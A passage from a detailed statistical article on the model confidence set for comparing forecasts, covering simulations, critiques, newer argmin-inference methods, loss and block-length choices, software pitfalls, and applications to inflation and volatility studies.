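| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.880 | 97.0 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.975 | 59.9 |
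| 100 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.976 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0 | 0.981 | 8.8 |

When all models are equally good, M\* contains all of them, and the confidence set should keep every one in at least 90% of samples. In the twelve designs of this kind with constant variance, it did so in 87.0% to 89.8% of samples. When one model is best, the set keeps it in well over 90% of samples, as the theory predicts.

Higher correlation between the models' losses makes the surviving set much smaller, because the differences between losses vary less. If two losses each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), which is 2 for uncorrelated losses and 0.1 at a correlation of 0.95. Over 250 periods, the standard error of the mean difference falls from 0.089 to 0.020, so the gap of 0.32 between the best and worst models grows from 3.5 standard errors to 16. Uncorrelated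 losses would need twenty times as many periods to give the same precision. In the table, the higher correlation cuts the average set from 6.5 models to 1.5 with ten candidates, and from 60 to 15 with a hundred.

A second experiment, which has the same programming error, varied the sample length. One, two or five of its ten models were best, and the others had an expected loss 0.2 higher. Removing all the inferior models took about 800 periods when there was one best model and about 500 when there were two or five. In long samples the average set was slightly smaller than M\*, because the test rejects a true null hypothesis in up to 10% of samples and the procedure then removes one of the best models. Correlation slightly reduced power in this experiment. Only models near each other in the list had strongly correlated losses, so most comparisons with the best model gained little from the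 correlation.

The corrigendum confirms that the paper's third experiment is sound, since it used T_R with its proper rule. The experiment compared how well twelve regressions fitted the data, using a version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. One wrong regression replaced the relevant variable with another whose correlation with it was 0.9. The 90% set kept this regression in 88% of samples with 50 observations, 49% of those with 100 and none of those with 500. It kept the right regression in every sample.

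When the authors reran the first two experiments and the inflation study correctly, T_max was conservative and gave relatively large sets. T_R gave smaller sets with proper coverage, and they now recommend it over T_max.

### Are the sets too large to be useful?

A set that keeps 60 of 100 models is little help in choosing a forecast. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method, because a large set indicates that the data are uninformative.

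The simulated numbers mostly support them. With 100 uncorrelated models and a spread of 0.32, the 60th-best model's expected loss is 0.19 above the best model's, or 2.1 standard errors. A direct Diebold–Mariano test of these two models alone, at the 5% level, would detect the difference in only slightly more than half of samples. Most survivors are closer to the best model than the 60th-best is.

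Aparicio and López de Prado (2018), in *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, argue against the method using simulated trading strategies. They ran the MCS with T_R to find how good the best strategy must be for the procedure to identify it within a year of trading. They measured quality by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. The required ratios were unrealistically high. For comparison, they put the S&P 500's Sharpe ratio at 0.38 between 1996 and 2014, and even the best hedge funds typically average below 2.

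A rough calculation gives similar magnitudes. Suppose two strategies have equal volatility and independent returns, one with a Sharpe ratio of S and the other with zero. After T years, the expected t-statistic of the difference is S√(T/2). For the t-statistic to have an even chance of reaching 1.96 after one year, S must be 2.8. If S is 0.38, it takes about 53 years.

No test could do much better with those data, so the result reflects the trading returns more than the MCS. It also assumes that the strategies are independent. Aparicio and López de Prado acknowledge that strategies are often correlated in practice and that correlation would shorten the sample needed. With a correlation of 0.95, the required sample falls from 53 years to less than three.

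They also complain that the MCS is not robust to multiple testing, since the strategies it selected did significantly worse on new data than in the sample used to select them. The theorem allows this because it limits the chance of dropping a best model, but not the number of lucky models that stay in the set when the sample is of ordinary size. A strategy's place in the set is therefore no evidence that it will make money.

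Bauer tested the MCS on highly correlated losses, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99 for most pairs of models. He simulated returns with heavy tails and changing volatility, and compared Value-at-Risk forecasts from the true model with those from four simplified ones. He used T_max and 75% sets. The table shows how often the procedure removed each model in the design with the heaviest tails.

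| Model | 10% Value-at-Risk, 1,000 days | 1% Value-at-Risk, 251 days |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 4% | 22% |
| Right tails, simplified volatility | 29% | 22% |
| Right volatility, normal tails | 90% | 2% |
| Simplified volatility, normal tails | 92% | 9% |
| Constant volatility | 100% | 59% |

In the first column the procedure works well, although it removes the second-best model in only 29% of samples. In the second column, it removes the true model far more often than the two models with normal tails, which have higher expected losses. Coverage is still 78%, above the required 75%, so a set can meet its guarantee even when the procedure removes a better model more often than worse ones. Bauer concludes that the MCS is unsuitable for detecting forecasts that understate risk at the 1% level. Even ten years of daily data did not reduce the set to the single best model.

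Adding candidates also reduced the procedure's power. With ten models instead of five, it kept the best model more often, but at the 5% and 10% levels it removed the two models with normal tails between 11% and 20% less often. Bauer attributes the lower power to the MCS p-values, which cannot fall from one round to the next, so each further elimination needs stronger evidence.

Uninformative data should give a large set, as Hansen and colleagues argue, but a given set may be larger than the data require. Their corrigendum is evidence of this, because T_R and T_max gave sets of different sizes from the same simulated losses.

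### Tests against a fixed reference model

White's reality check uses a bootstrap to test whether the largest average improvement among all the candidates over the reference model could be due to luck. Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability (SPA) divides each improvement by its standard error, which raises power and makes the test less sensitive to poor candidates.

The MCS can also show whether any candidate beats a given reference model, since a reference outside the set is significantly worse than some rival. An SPA test is less useful for finding the best models. If it rejects, it shows that at least one model beats the reference, but it does not identify all the best models. If it does not reject, the reference may be one of the best, but so may several others.

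A researcher could get a confidence set by running an SPA test with each candidate in turn as the reference and keeping those that no rival significantly beats. To guarantee 1 − α coverage, each of the m tests would need a level of α/m. With 100 models and a 90% set, that is 0.001 per test, and Hansen and colleagues warn that this would substantially reduce power. The SPA null also consists of inequalities, because the reference may be equal to or better than its rivals. The distribution of the statistic therefore depends on the unknown number of rivals that are exactly equal to the reference, which further reduces power. The MCS tests avoid this problem because their nulls contain only equalities.

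Barde points out that White designed the reality check so that researchers in different places could add models to a comparison later, as long as they shared the bootstrap indexes and the test statistics computed so far. The usual MCS algorithm needs all the candidate models at the start. Barde's version removes this restriction for T_R by adding models one at a time.

### Newer confidence sets for the best model

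Statisticians have worked on confidence sets for the best of several populations since the 1950s, and recent papers call the problem argmin inference. Kim and Ramdas distinguish three guarantees that such a set can offer:

- **Weak coverage:** the set contains at least one of the best models with probability 1 − α.
- **Pointwise coverage:** each best model is in the set with probability 1 − α.
- **Uniform coverage:** the set contains all the best models at once with probability 1 − α.

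The MCS is designed to have uniform coverage, the strictest of the three guarantees. Suppose ten models tie for best. A set with 90% pointwise coverage may omit any given one of them in 10% of samples. If the omissions were independent, the set would contain all ten in only 35% of samples (0.9^10). If only one model is best, the three guarantees are the same.

Kim and Ramdas's own method offers pointwise coverage and tests each candidate separately. It splits the sample in half and uses the second half to find the candidate's strongest rival, the one with the lowest average loss or the largest standardised advantage. It then uses the first half for a one-sided t-test of the candidate against that rival, and keeps the candidate unless it is significantly worse. Because the rival is chosen on separate data, the test can use the ordinary critical value, 1.28 for a 90% set, however many candidates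 there are. A Bonferroni correction for 99 rivals would require about 3.09. However, each step uses only half of the data.

The method is also much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds with 100 models and 1,000 observations, against 633 seconds for the R package for the MCS with its default 5,000 resamples. Kim and Ramdas say that the MCS often has low power and that its sets tend to be very wide in practice. Part of the extra width comes from the MCS's stricter guarantee, so comparing set sizes alone favours their method. For uniform coverage they propose two variants. One divides α by the number of candidates. The other divides α by an estimate of how many models could be tied for best, which brings coverage much closer to the nominal level.

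They also prove that no method with pointwise coverage can reliably exclude a model whose gap to the best is much smaller than 1/√n. This threshold rises towards √(log m/n) when many rivals are hard to tell apart from the best. For n = 250 periods and m = 100 models, the two thresholds are about 0.06 and 0.14 standard deviations of the loss, up to a constant factor. In the 2011 design with 100 models and a spread of 0.32, neighbouring models are 0.003 apart, so any valid set would have to keep many of them.

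The new method's main drawback for forecasts over time is that its theory assumes independent observations. This assumption suits a machine-learning model scored on separate test items, but not twelve-month inflation forecasts whose errors overlap. The MCS handles such dependence with a block bootstrap.

Another recent method, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), combines cross-validation with weighted comparisons between models. In Kim and Ramdas's simulations, it excluded a best model up to five percentage points too often, and the excess did not shrink as the sample grew from 500 to 5,000 observations. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adds that the proof of the method's validity requires a condition that can fail when the models' losses are highly correlated, as they often are for forecasting models, including Bauer's. The paper proposes a confidence set that allows for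 ties and does not need this condition.

Two methods with similar names have different aims. Bauer and Kazak's *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) looks for the best forecasts within a particular economic regime, such as a period of market stress. *Model selection confidence sets for time series models* (De Bortoli, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) looks for the model that generated the data. It compares each candidate with a large model containing all the available variables and lags, and keeps those that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. Its guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates, which the MCS does not assume. A model can pass this test without forecasting especially well, and a simple model that omits a relevant variable can fail it and still produce the best forecasts.

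## Choices to make before running the procedure

The 1 − α guarantee covers one run of the procedure with settings fixed in advance. A researcher who tries several losses, lists of competing forecasts and block lengths, then reports the most convenient set, loses that guarantee. These choices can matter a lot. In Hansen and colleagues' inflation study, one Phillips curve forecast has an MCS p-value of 0.74 under one reasonable set-up and 0.02 under another.

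### The loss function

The loss has to fit the purpose of the forecast. The mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error, as Gneiting's example of three forecasters illustrates. Value-at-Risk forecasts need a quantile loss. For the 1% quantile, the loss is 0.01 times the distance between return and forecast when the return is above the forecast, and 0.99 times that distance when it is below. The true 1% quantile minimises the expected value of this loss.

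Expected shortfall, the average return on days below the Value-at-Risk threshold, has no loss function that the correct forecast minimizes on average, but there is one for Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall together. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* therefore scores the two forecasts jointly, using a loss called FZ0.

Volatility forecasts are harder to evaluate because nobody observes volatility, even afterwards. Researchers compare the forecast with a proxy, such as the day's squared return or the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. The squared return equals the variance on average if the mean return is zero, but for normal returns its standard deviation is 1.4 times that variance.

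Andrew Patton worked out in 2011 which losses still rank volatility forecasts correctly when the proxy is noisy but unbiased. The two most used are the squared error of the variance, whose average is the MSE, and QLIKE:

QLIKE = log(h) + s²/h

Here h is the variance forecast and s² is the proxy. With squared error, the noise in the proxy adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so it cancels from the expected loss differences. In QLIKE the proxy appears only in s²/h, so the expected loss is the same as if s² were the true variance. Under both losses, the set of superior models is the same as it would be if the variance were measured perfectly.

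Many other losses fail this test. The R package MCS offers six losses for volatility, and the table shows which forecast each one favours if returns are normal and the proxy is the squared return.

| Loss in the R package | What it measures | Forecast with the lowest expected loss, as a multiple of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| SE2 | Squared difference between variances | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | See formula above | 1.00 |
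| SE1 | Squared difference between standard deviations | 0.64 |
| AE1 | Absolute difference between standard deviations | 0.455 |
| AE2 | Absolute difference between variances | 0.455 |
| R2LOG | Squared logarithm of the ratio of variances | 0.28 |

Under the last four losses, a model that understates risk can beat one that gets it exactly right, and more data will not fix this. A more precise proxy reduces the problem. SE1 is the package's default loss, according to its manual, *Model Confidence Set Procedure* (Catania, 2026).

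The choice between squared error and QLIKE depends on how much turbulent days should count. Suppose a model forecasts twice the true variance. The squared error is 1 if the true variance is 1 and 625 if it is 25, so a few crisis days can decide the comparison. One sign of this is that the model confidence set changes when the researcher leaves out the five most turbulent days. QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the true variance, so it penalises both forecasts equally. It also penalises a forecast of half the true variance more than a forecast of double, which suits risk management.

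Relative QLIKE losses depend on the units of returns. Suppose the true variance is 1 when returns are in per cent, and two models forecast 1 and 2. Their QLIKE losses are 1.00 and 1.19, so the second looks 19% worse. With returns in decimals, the same losses are −8.21 and −8.02, and the ratio of 0.98 makes the worse model look 2% better. The difference is 0.19 in both cases, so the units do not affect the MCS. For ratios, a better version is s²/h − log(s²/h) − 1, which is zero for a perfect forecast and does not depend on units.

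### The candidate set

The MCS provides no information about models outside M0, as Hansen and colleagues point out. A model's p-value also depends on which rivals are in the comparison. In their inflation study, they compared the Phillips curve forecast of US consumer prices for 1984 to 1996 once with 18 rivals, mostly regressions on a single economic indicator, and once with 23 rivals, mostly factor models and combinations that pool many indicators. The table gives the Phillips curve forecast's MCS p-values with twelve-month blocks, using the expanding-window results from the appendix.

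| Rivals | Rolling window (RMSE 1.388) | Expanding window (RMSE 1.371) |
|---|---|---|
| 18, mostly single-indicator regressions | 0.736 | 0.744 |
| 23, mostly factor models and combinations | 0.022 | 0.358 |

In the rolling-window column, the Phillips curve forecast and its root mean squared error (RMSE) are the same in both rows, and the yearly no-change forecast is the best in both comparisons. But five of the 18 rivals in the first list have a lower RMSE than the Phillips curve, compared with 16 of the 23 in the second. The Phillips curve forecast is in the 75% set in one comparison and not even in the 95% set in the other.

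The monthly no-change forecast, the worst in both lists, shows the same effect. Its p-value is 0.122 in the first comparison, which puts it in the 90% set, and 0.000 in the second.

The faulty code produced these p-values, but correct code would not remove their dependence on rivals, which comes from the method.

A long list makes it more likely that M0 includes a really good model, but it reduces power, as Bauer's simulations showed. The list should include the usual reference model and every serious competitor, and the researcher should draw it up before seeing the evaluation losses. If someone tries 200 specifications on the evaluation data and enters only the ten best, the procedure doesn't account for the other 190, and the winner may well be a "lucky" model in Corradi and Distaso's sense. Rerunning the procedure without a group of weak rivals is a useful check. If a borderline model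 then enters or leaves the set, the paper should report both results.

### How the forecasts are estimated

Most models have parameters that researchers re-estimate as new data arrive. An expanding window uses all the data up to the forecast date, while a rolling window uses a fixed number of recent observations.

The bootstrap requires the distribution of loss differences to stay the same over time. With an expanding window, later forecasts use more data and have less estimation error, so the loss differences between models tend to change. Hansen and colleagues consider stationarity implausible under this scheme and used rolling windows for their main results, although the Stock and Watson study they were revisiting had used expanding ones.

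The choice of estimation window matters when two models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. For example, a forecast of inflation from its own past is the Phillips curve equation without unemployment. If unemployment does not help predict inflation, its estimated coefficient approaches zero as an expanding window grows, and the two forecasts become the same. The mean loss difference and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. A rolling window avoids this because the estimation error never disappears. Another option is to estimate the parameters once, on data from before the evaluation period, and compare the forecasts given those estimates.

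Hansen and colleagues write that the expanding scheme gives results very similar to those of the rolling one. The p-values are similar in the first row of the table above (0.744 and 0.736) but not in the second (0.358 and 0.022). The estimation scheme affects the forecasts as well as the validity of the test. The Phillips curve's RMSE is 1.371 under one scheme and 1.388 under the other, and most of its rivals' forecasts changed too. The gap in the second row therefore does not show how much the violated assumption affected the p-value.

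Rolling windows discard old data and make the window length part of the model. The tail-risk study re-estimates every model on the latest 1,500 days and compares 3,513 daily forecasts. Its confidence sets therefore apply to models estimated on 1,500 days, and a model with many parameters might do better with 3,000. If the right length is unclear, the researcher can include the same model with two window lengths as separate candidates.

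If the relative accuracy of two models is stable, a plot of the running total of their loss differences should look roughly like a straight line with noise around it. A line that bends or flattens suggests that the relative accuracy changed, which makes a single set for the whole period hard to interpret.

### Block length

Blocks that are too short break up the dependence between neighbouring periods, so the bootstrap underestimates the standard errors and eliminates too many models. Take again the loss differences whose correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step. In a long sample, the block bootstrap would turn a naive t-statistic of 2.5 into these values:

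| Block length | Estimated variance relative to the ordinary one | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 2.34 | 1.63 |
| 12 | 2.67 | 1.53 |
| Correct value | 3.00 | 1.44 |

Forecasts made h periods ahead overlap, so h is a sensible minimum for the block length, or twelve months for twelve-month inflation forecasts.

Very long blocks cause the same error by making the resamples too similar to each other. If a circular block is as long as the sample, every resample contains each period once, so its mean never changes and the estimated standard error is zero. The problem starts well before blocks reach that length.

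In *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting*, Karthick and Moharir (2025) compare five models over a 120-day test window and set the block length equal to the forecast horizon, which goes up to 70 days. At that horizon, each resample consists of one full block and 50 days of another. Even if the loss differences were independent, circular blocks of this length would give on average only about half the true variance, which would inflate the t-statistics by about 40%. With dependent differences, the inflation would be greater.

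At horizons of 63 and 70 days, their own model is the only one in the 90% set, and the other models have p-values of at most 0.037. They conclude that the gain is "structural rather than accidental". At 70 days, its MSE is much lower than that of the next best model, at 10.8 against 29.1 (in units of ten million). But 120 days contain fewer than two separate 70-day periods, a limitation that no choice of block length can fix.

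Between these extremes there are several rules:

- arch uses the square root of the number of periods by default, which is about 12 for 153 months and 45 for 2,000 days. Its documentation advises users to choose a length that suits their data instead.
- The R package fits autoregressions to all the pairwise loss differences and takes the largest number of significant coefficients, with a minimum of three.
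- A third rule computes an optimal length from the autocorrelations of a series. The length grows with the cube root of the sample size, as the formula in the documentation of arch shows. For the loss differences in the table above, it gives circular blocks of about 7 for 153 periods and 17 for 2,000.

R Documentation's *Compute Optimal Block Length for Stationary and Circular Bootstrap* caps the block length in its version of the third rule at the smaller of three times the square root of the sample size and a third of the sample size. For 120 days the cap is 33, less than half the longest block in the Bitcoin study. Block-length calculations should use the loss differences, since the losses themselves are often more persistent.

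Comparing many forecasts produces many difference series, which makes the right block length hard to estimate. Hansen and colleagues advise trying several lengths and checking that the result does not depend on them. Their appendix does this for the inflation forecasts with blocks of 6, 9 and 12 months. The rolling-window comparison with factor models has 96 p-values for each block length (24 forecasts, two price indexes and two periods). Only six forecasts change status as the blocks get longer, with three entering the 90% set and three leaving it.

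The largest of these changes is in the p-value of a one-factor interest-rate forecast of consumer spending prices for 1984 to 1996, which is 0.029 with six-month blocks, 0.085 with nine-month blocks and 0.161 with twelve-month blocks. Twelve-month blocks are the right choice for a twelve-month forecast, so this one narrowly belongs in the 90% set.

### Resamples and confidence level

The number of resamples, B, affects only the random error of the p-values, so increasing it does not correct for a bad block length. If the true bootstrap p-value is 0.10, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.009 with 1,000 resamples and 0.004 with 5,000. A model with a reported p-value of 0.09 may therefore enter the 90% set when the procedure is rerun with another random seed. An older manual for the R function *MCSprocedure* gives 5,000 as the default, but the current version uses 1,000.

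The significance level α determines how readily the procedure drops models. A 95% set (α = 0.05) rarely drops a best model but often keeps many poor ones, so it suits a researcher who wants to avoid discarding a good model too early. A 75% set (α = 0.25) is shorter and suits someone who needs a short list from a modest sample, though the procedure may drop a best model in up to a quarter of samples. Reporting the MCS p-values lets readers form the set at any level. If many p-values lie close to the chosen α, which models end up in the set is largely a matter of chance.

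### T_max or T_R

The corrigendum recommends T_R, and an example in Bernardi and Catania supports that choice. They compare 40 volatility models by their forecasts of 1% Value-at-Risk over 2,000 days. With T_max, the 80% set keeps 31 of them. The lowest T_R p-value among those 31 models is 0.157, which is below 0.20, so T_R would have rejected equality among them and continued eliminating.

The two statistics also respond differently to near-duplicates, which are common when a study includes many variants of one model. Copies of a model shift the average loss that T_max uses. In the earlier example with mean losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.40, model 2 was 0.10 better than the average. If the list contained ten copies of model 1, the average would fall to 1.04 and model 2 would be slightly worse than average, even with the same forecasts. T_R uses only pairwise comparisons, and exact copies add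 no new ones, so it would not change.

If the two statistics give very different sets, the likely causes are clusters of similar models or a few models with very erratic losses, and the pairwise t-statistics are worth checking.

### Software defaults and traps

The two common packages differ in almost every default, so the same loss table can produce different sets.

| Setting | R package MCS, version 0.2.1 | Python package arch |
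|---|---|---|
| Significance level | 0.15 | None, the user must supply it |
| Statistic | T_max | T_R |
| Resamples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Block length | From autoregressions, at least 3 | Square root of the number of periods |
| Blocks | Fixed length, no wrapping around | Random length, with wrapping around |

The last row matters most in short samples. If blocks do not wrap around, the resamples contain the first and last periods too rarely. With 120 periods and blocks of 12, only one of the 109 possible blocks contains the first period, while twelve contain a period in the middle. arch's *Time-series Bootstraps* page advises against this kind of bootstrap for that reason.

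Large candidate sets can also exhaust a computer's memory. With 1,000 models and 5,000 resamples, storing every pairwise difference takes about 40 gigabytes, while storing only the mean losses takes 40 megabytes. The current R version stores only the means. For T_R with thousands of models, Barde's algorithm is better. T_max needs less computation to begin with, because its work per round grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs.

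Several mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice:

1. Transposing the loss table. Both packages expect periods in rows and models in columns. Bernardi and Catania describe the table the other way round in their text, although their own example has 2,000 rows and 40 columns. A transposed table makes the software treat each day as a model.
2. Confusing α with the confidence level. A 90% set needs 0.10. Bernardi and Catania call this argument the confidence level, but entering 0.90 would keep only models with p-values of at least 0.90.
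3. Giving variances to the R package's volatility losses, which expect standard deviations. With squared returns as the proxy, QLIKE would then favour a forecast of 1.73 times the true variance.
4. Entering 0.99 instead of 0.01 for a 99% Value-at-Risk on the lower tail. The loss would then reward forecasts of the 99th percentile of returns, so the models that understate risk most would tend to win.
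5. Copying a formula with a misprint, such as the reversed inequality in step 3(c) of the appendix by Hansen and colleagues, or Bernardi and Catania's elimination rule for T_max. Bernardi and Catania also average each loss difference over the number of models instead of the number of periods.
6. Treating old output as MCS p-values. In Bernardi and Catania's example, 18 of the 31 surviving models have a T_max p-value of 1.0000. The printed values fall steadily as each model's t-statistic rises, which suggests that the program compared each model separately with the last round's null distribution. The current version reports running maxima, as the definition requires.
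7. Relying on the text of arch's documentation, which gives 0.05 as the default significance level, although the function has no default.

A test on simulated data catches several of these. The example in Catania's manual draws 500 standard normal outcomes and compares eleven constant forecasts, from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, under squared error. Zero is the best forecast. Over 500 periods, the forecasts of ±0.5 should be about 5.6 standard errors worse than zero, and those of ±0.1 only about 1.1. A correct program should eliminate ±0.5 with p-values near zero and usually keep zero and the forecasts closest to it, while a program with the reversed inequality would keep all eleven.

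## Running the procedure period by period and series by series

Each run of the procedure needs a table of losses, and the researcher has to decide which periods and series the table covers. Three common ways of choosing the periods are all called "period by period".

| What the researcher does | Question it answers | Observations it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Records a loss every period and enters them all in one run | Which models have the lowest expected loss over the whole stretch? | Enough periods in total, often several hundred |
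| Runs the procedure again for each subsample or rolling window | Which models were best in each stretch? | Enough periods in every window |
| Updates the set as each outcome arrives | Which models are best so far, and is it time to stop? | No minimum, but more than one test on a date fixed in advance |

No version of the procedure gives a confidence set for a single day. One day's losses are enough to rank the models but not to estimate how much the ranking would vary, so there is no standard error.

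Splitting the sample lets the results differ between periods, but makes each result less precise. Suppose the gap between two models gives an expected t-statistic of 4 over 600 months. In each of ten 60-month windows, the expected t-statistic is 4/√10, or about 1.3. A test at the 10% level almost always detects the gap in the full sample, but in only about 35% of the windows. If the forecasts look twelve months ahead, a 60-month window also contains only five non-overlapping twelve-month blocks, so a bootstrap with blocks of that length has very little to resample.

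When a 60-month rolling window moves forward one month at a time, consecutive windows share 59 months of data. If a model is excluded from the confidence set for twelve windows in a row, those exclusions are therefore not independent evidence against it, and a single period of poor forecasts may explain all of them.

### Inflation before and after 1984

The inflation study by Hansen and colleagues covers two periods, January 1970 to December 1983 and January 1984 to September 1996. Stock and Watson had already split the data at that point because the behaviour of inflation changed, so the split does not depend on the confidence sets. The table shows five of the 19 forecasts of consumer price inflation. The last two forecasts in the table replace the unemployment rate in the Phillips curve equation with another variable.

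| Forecast | RMSE, 1970–1983 | MCS p-value | RMSE, 1984–1996 | MCS p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the past month | 3.290 | 0.001 | 2.140 | 0.122 |
| No change from the past year | 2.798 | 0.006 | 1.207 | 1.00 |
| Phillips curve | 2.637 | 0.034 | 1.388 | 0.736 |
| Change in the unemployment rate | 2.296 | 0.631 | 1.429 | 0.691 |
| Building permits | 2.114 | 1.00 | 1.582 | 0.579 |

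The p-values come from the faulty code described earlier, but the root mean squared errors do not depend on it.

For 1970–1983 the 75% set contains seven forecasts, all of which use measures of economic activity or the labour market. Both no-change forecasts fall outside even the 95% set. This agrees with Stock and Watson's case for the Phillips curve. For 1984–1996 the 75% set contains every forecast except the monthly no-change one. The yearly no-change forecast has the lowest error and therefore a p-value of 1.00, whereas its p-value was 0.006 in the earlier period. This agrees with Atkeson and Ohanian, who used that forecast as their benchmark.

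In 1970–1983 the Phillips curve had a lower error than both no-change forecasts, so the choice of naive forecast, which explains their dispute, mattered only in the later period.

The sets also qualify both sides' claims. The Phillips curve that uses the unemployment rate itself falls outside the 90% set for 1970–1983, while the version that uses the change in unemployment is well inside it. In the later period the Phillips curve did worse than the yearly no-change forecast, but it stays in the 75% set, so the data don't establish that it is a worse forecast. The article's introduction overstates the case against the monthly no-change forecast by saying it is never in the set. It is in the 90% set for 1984–1996, though in none of the 75% sets.

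The model confidence set is larger for 1984–1996, but the errors do not suggest that the forecasts had become equally good. In 1970–1983 the yearly no-change forecast had an MSE 75% above the best forecast's and a p-value of 0.006. In 1984–1996 the building permits forecast had an MSE 72% above the best forecast's, but its p-value was 0.579. The two periods also have similar numbers of months, 168 and 153. Hansen and colleagues attribute the difference to inflation, which was volatile and persistent in the earlier period and smooth in the later one. A calm period has few episodes that distinguish good forecasts from poor ones.

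The contrast is weaker in the second comparison, which has 24 forecasts, mostly factor models and combinations. The 75% set contains eight forecasts for 1970–1983 and eleven for the later period. Five forecasts are in both sets, and four of these use only indicators of real activity. The best forecast for the earlier period, a single factor drawn from all the indicators, is not in the later set, with a p-value of 0.186.

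Different sets in two periods do not prove that the ranking changed. Suppose model A's mean loss exceeds B's by 0.40 in the early period, with a standard error of 0.15, and by 0.10 in the later period, with a standard error of 0.20. The t-statistics are 2.7 and 0.5, so the procedure drops A from the early set and keeps it in the later one. The gap changes by 0.30. If the periods are independent, the standard error of that change is √(0.15² + 0.20²), or 0.25, and its t-statistic is 1.2. A researcher who wants to claim a change should test the difference between the gaps directly.

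### Joint coverage over several sets

The 90% guarantee applies to each set separately. If ten windows give independent sets, and each contains all the best models with probability exactly 0.90, then all ten do with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On average, one of the ten sets omits a best model, and the output does not show which one.

Sets from overlapping windows are not independent. If ten 90% sets always failed together, the probability that all ten succeed would be 0.90. Without knowing the dependence, a researcher who wants 90% confidence for all ten together needs the Bonferroni correction, which requires a 99% level for each set. Even if the sets were independent, the permitted α for each would rise only from 0.010 to 0.0105. Raising the level from 90% to 99% makes the set larger in every window.

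The 0.35 figure is a worst case that applies to windows in which several models tie for best. In one of the 2011 simulations with a single best model out of ten, the 90% set kept that model in 99% of samples. At that rate, ten independent sets would all contain the best model about 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to keeping only the models that survive in every window. If a best model has a 90% chance of surviving in each of ten independent windows, this rule discards it about 65% of the time.

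### Inclusion rates

Studies of many series often report a model's inclusion rate, the share of the separate confidence sets that contain it. Bauer and Kazak chart how often each of 20 risk models is in the set for each of 30 stocks. For each of seven volatility models, Zhao and Qiao (2026), in *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, count how many of eight stock markets keep the model in the 90% set. The table gives their results under squared error for forecasts one trading date ahead.

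| Model | Description | Average MSE over markets | Markets in which the 90% set keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA-Trans-HAR | HAR forecast plus a limited neural-network correction | 0.159 | 7 |
| HAR | Regression on the market's own past volatility | 0.161 | 2 |
| Pure-ST | Neural network without a HAR part | 0.163 | 8 |
| VHAR | HAR with the past volatility of all eight markets | 0.165 | 6 |
| DCRNN-HAR | Neural network on a changing graph of markets, with a HAR part | 0.165 | 7 |
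| HAR-KS | HAR plus the other markets' latest volatility | 0.167 | 6 |
| GNN-HAR | Neural network on a fixed graph of markets, with a HAR part | 0.185 | 2 |

HAR has the second-lowest average MSE but ties for the fewest appearances in the confidence sets. VHAR has a higher average MSE than HAR but stays in three times as many sets. This is likely because PGA-Trans-HAR, the model that Zhao and Qiao propose, starts from the HAR forecast and adjusts it, so the two models' losses move together and the test can detect even a small gap between them. Zhao and Qiao's pairwise tests fit this explanation, since PGA-Trans-HAR is significantly more accurate than HAR in five markets and than VHAR in none.

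Zhao and Qiao report in their abstract that their model stays in 47 of 48 confidence sets under squared error, one for each combination of eight markets, three forecast horizons and two versions of the test period. Pure-ST stays in all 48, although its average MSE is above HAR's at every horizon. The 48 sets are far from independent, because one version of the test period is the other without the dates on which at least one market was closed.

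A weak model can have a high inclusion rate simply because the data are scarce. Suppose model B is worse than model A on each of many series, with an expected t-statistic of 1 for the difference. A test at the 10% level removes B from about 26% of the sets, so its inclusion rate is about 74%. If each series had four times as many observations and B's forecasts were no worse, the expected t-statistic would be 2 and B's inclusion rate would drop to about 36%.

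Inclusion rates therefore need to be reported with set size. The counts in the table add up to 38, so the average set keeps 4.75 of the seven models and, on average, a model is in about 68% of the sets. An inclusion rate of 75% is unremarkable here, but it would mean much more if the average set held two models.

A model that is among the best on every series should appear in at least about 90% of the 90% sets on average, if the samples are long enough for the guarantee to hold. A much lower inclusion rate is evidence that the model is not best everywhere. If the eight markets were independent, a best model would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of staying in two sets or fewer, so HAR's count of two is hard to explain as bad luck, even allowing for some dependence between markets. The chance of staying in six or fewer would be 19%, so VHAR's count of six is no evidence against it. A high rate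 doesn't show that a model is best everywhere, because it can come from uninformative data as well as from good forecasts.

*HARd to Beat* (Audrino and Chassot, 2024) compares volatility models on 1,445 stocks. With a separate 90% set for each stock, up to about 145 sets can be expected to omit a best model. Audrino and Chassot also find that HAR's errors rise substantially when they re-estimate it every two or five days instead of daily, so its inclusion rate depends on how the study fitted it.

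### Pooling all the series into one set

A pooled set is instead meant to contain the models with the lowest expected loss on average over all the series. The researcher averages each model's losses over the series on each date, which gives one table with dates in rows and models in columns, and runs the procedure once. Pooling can be much more powerful than counting. In the example of models A and B, 100 independent series with an expected t-statistic of 1 each give a pooled t-statistic of about 10, so the procedure removes B with near certainty.

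Real series are rarely independent. If K series have loss differences with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of their average is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. With 166 series and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 34, so they carry about as much information as five independent series. A researcher who stacked the series, treating 166 series over 1,000 dates as 166,000 independent observations, would get standard errors almost six times too small and eliminate far too many models. Averaging by date first avoids this, because the bootstrap then draws whole dates and keeps the dependence between series on the same date.

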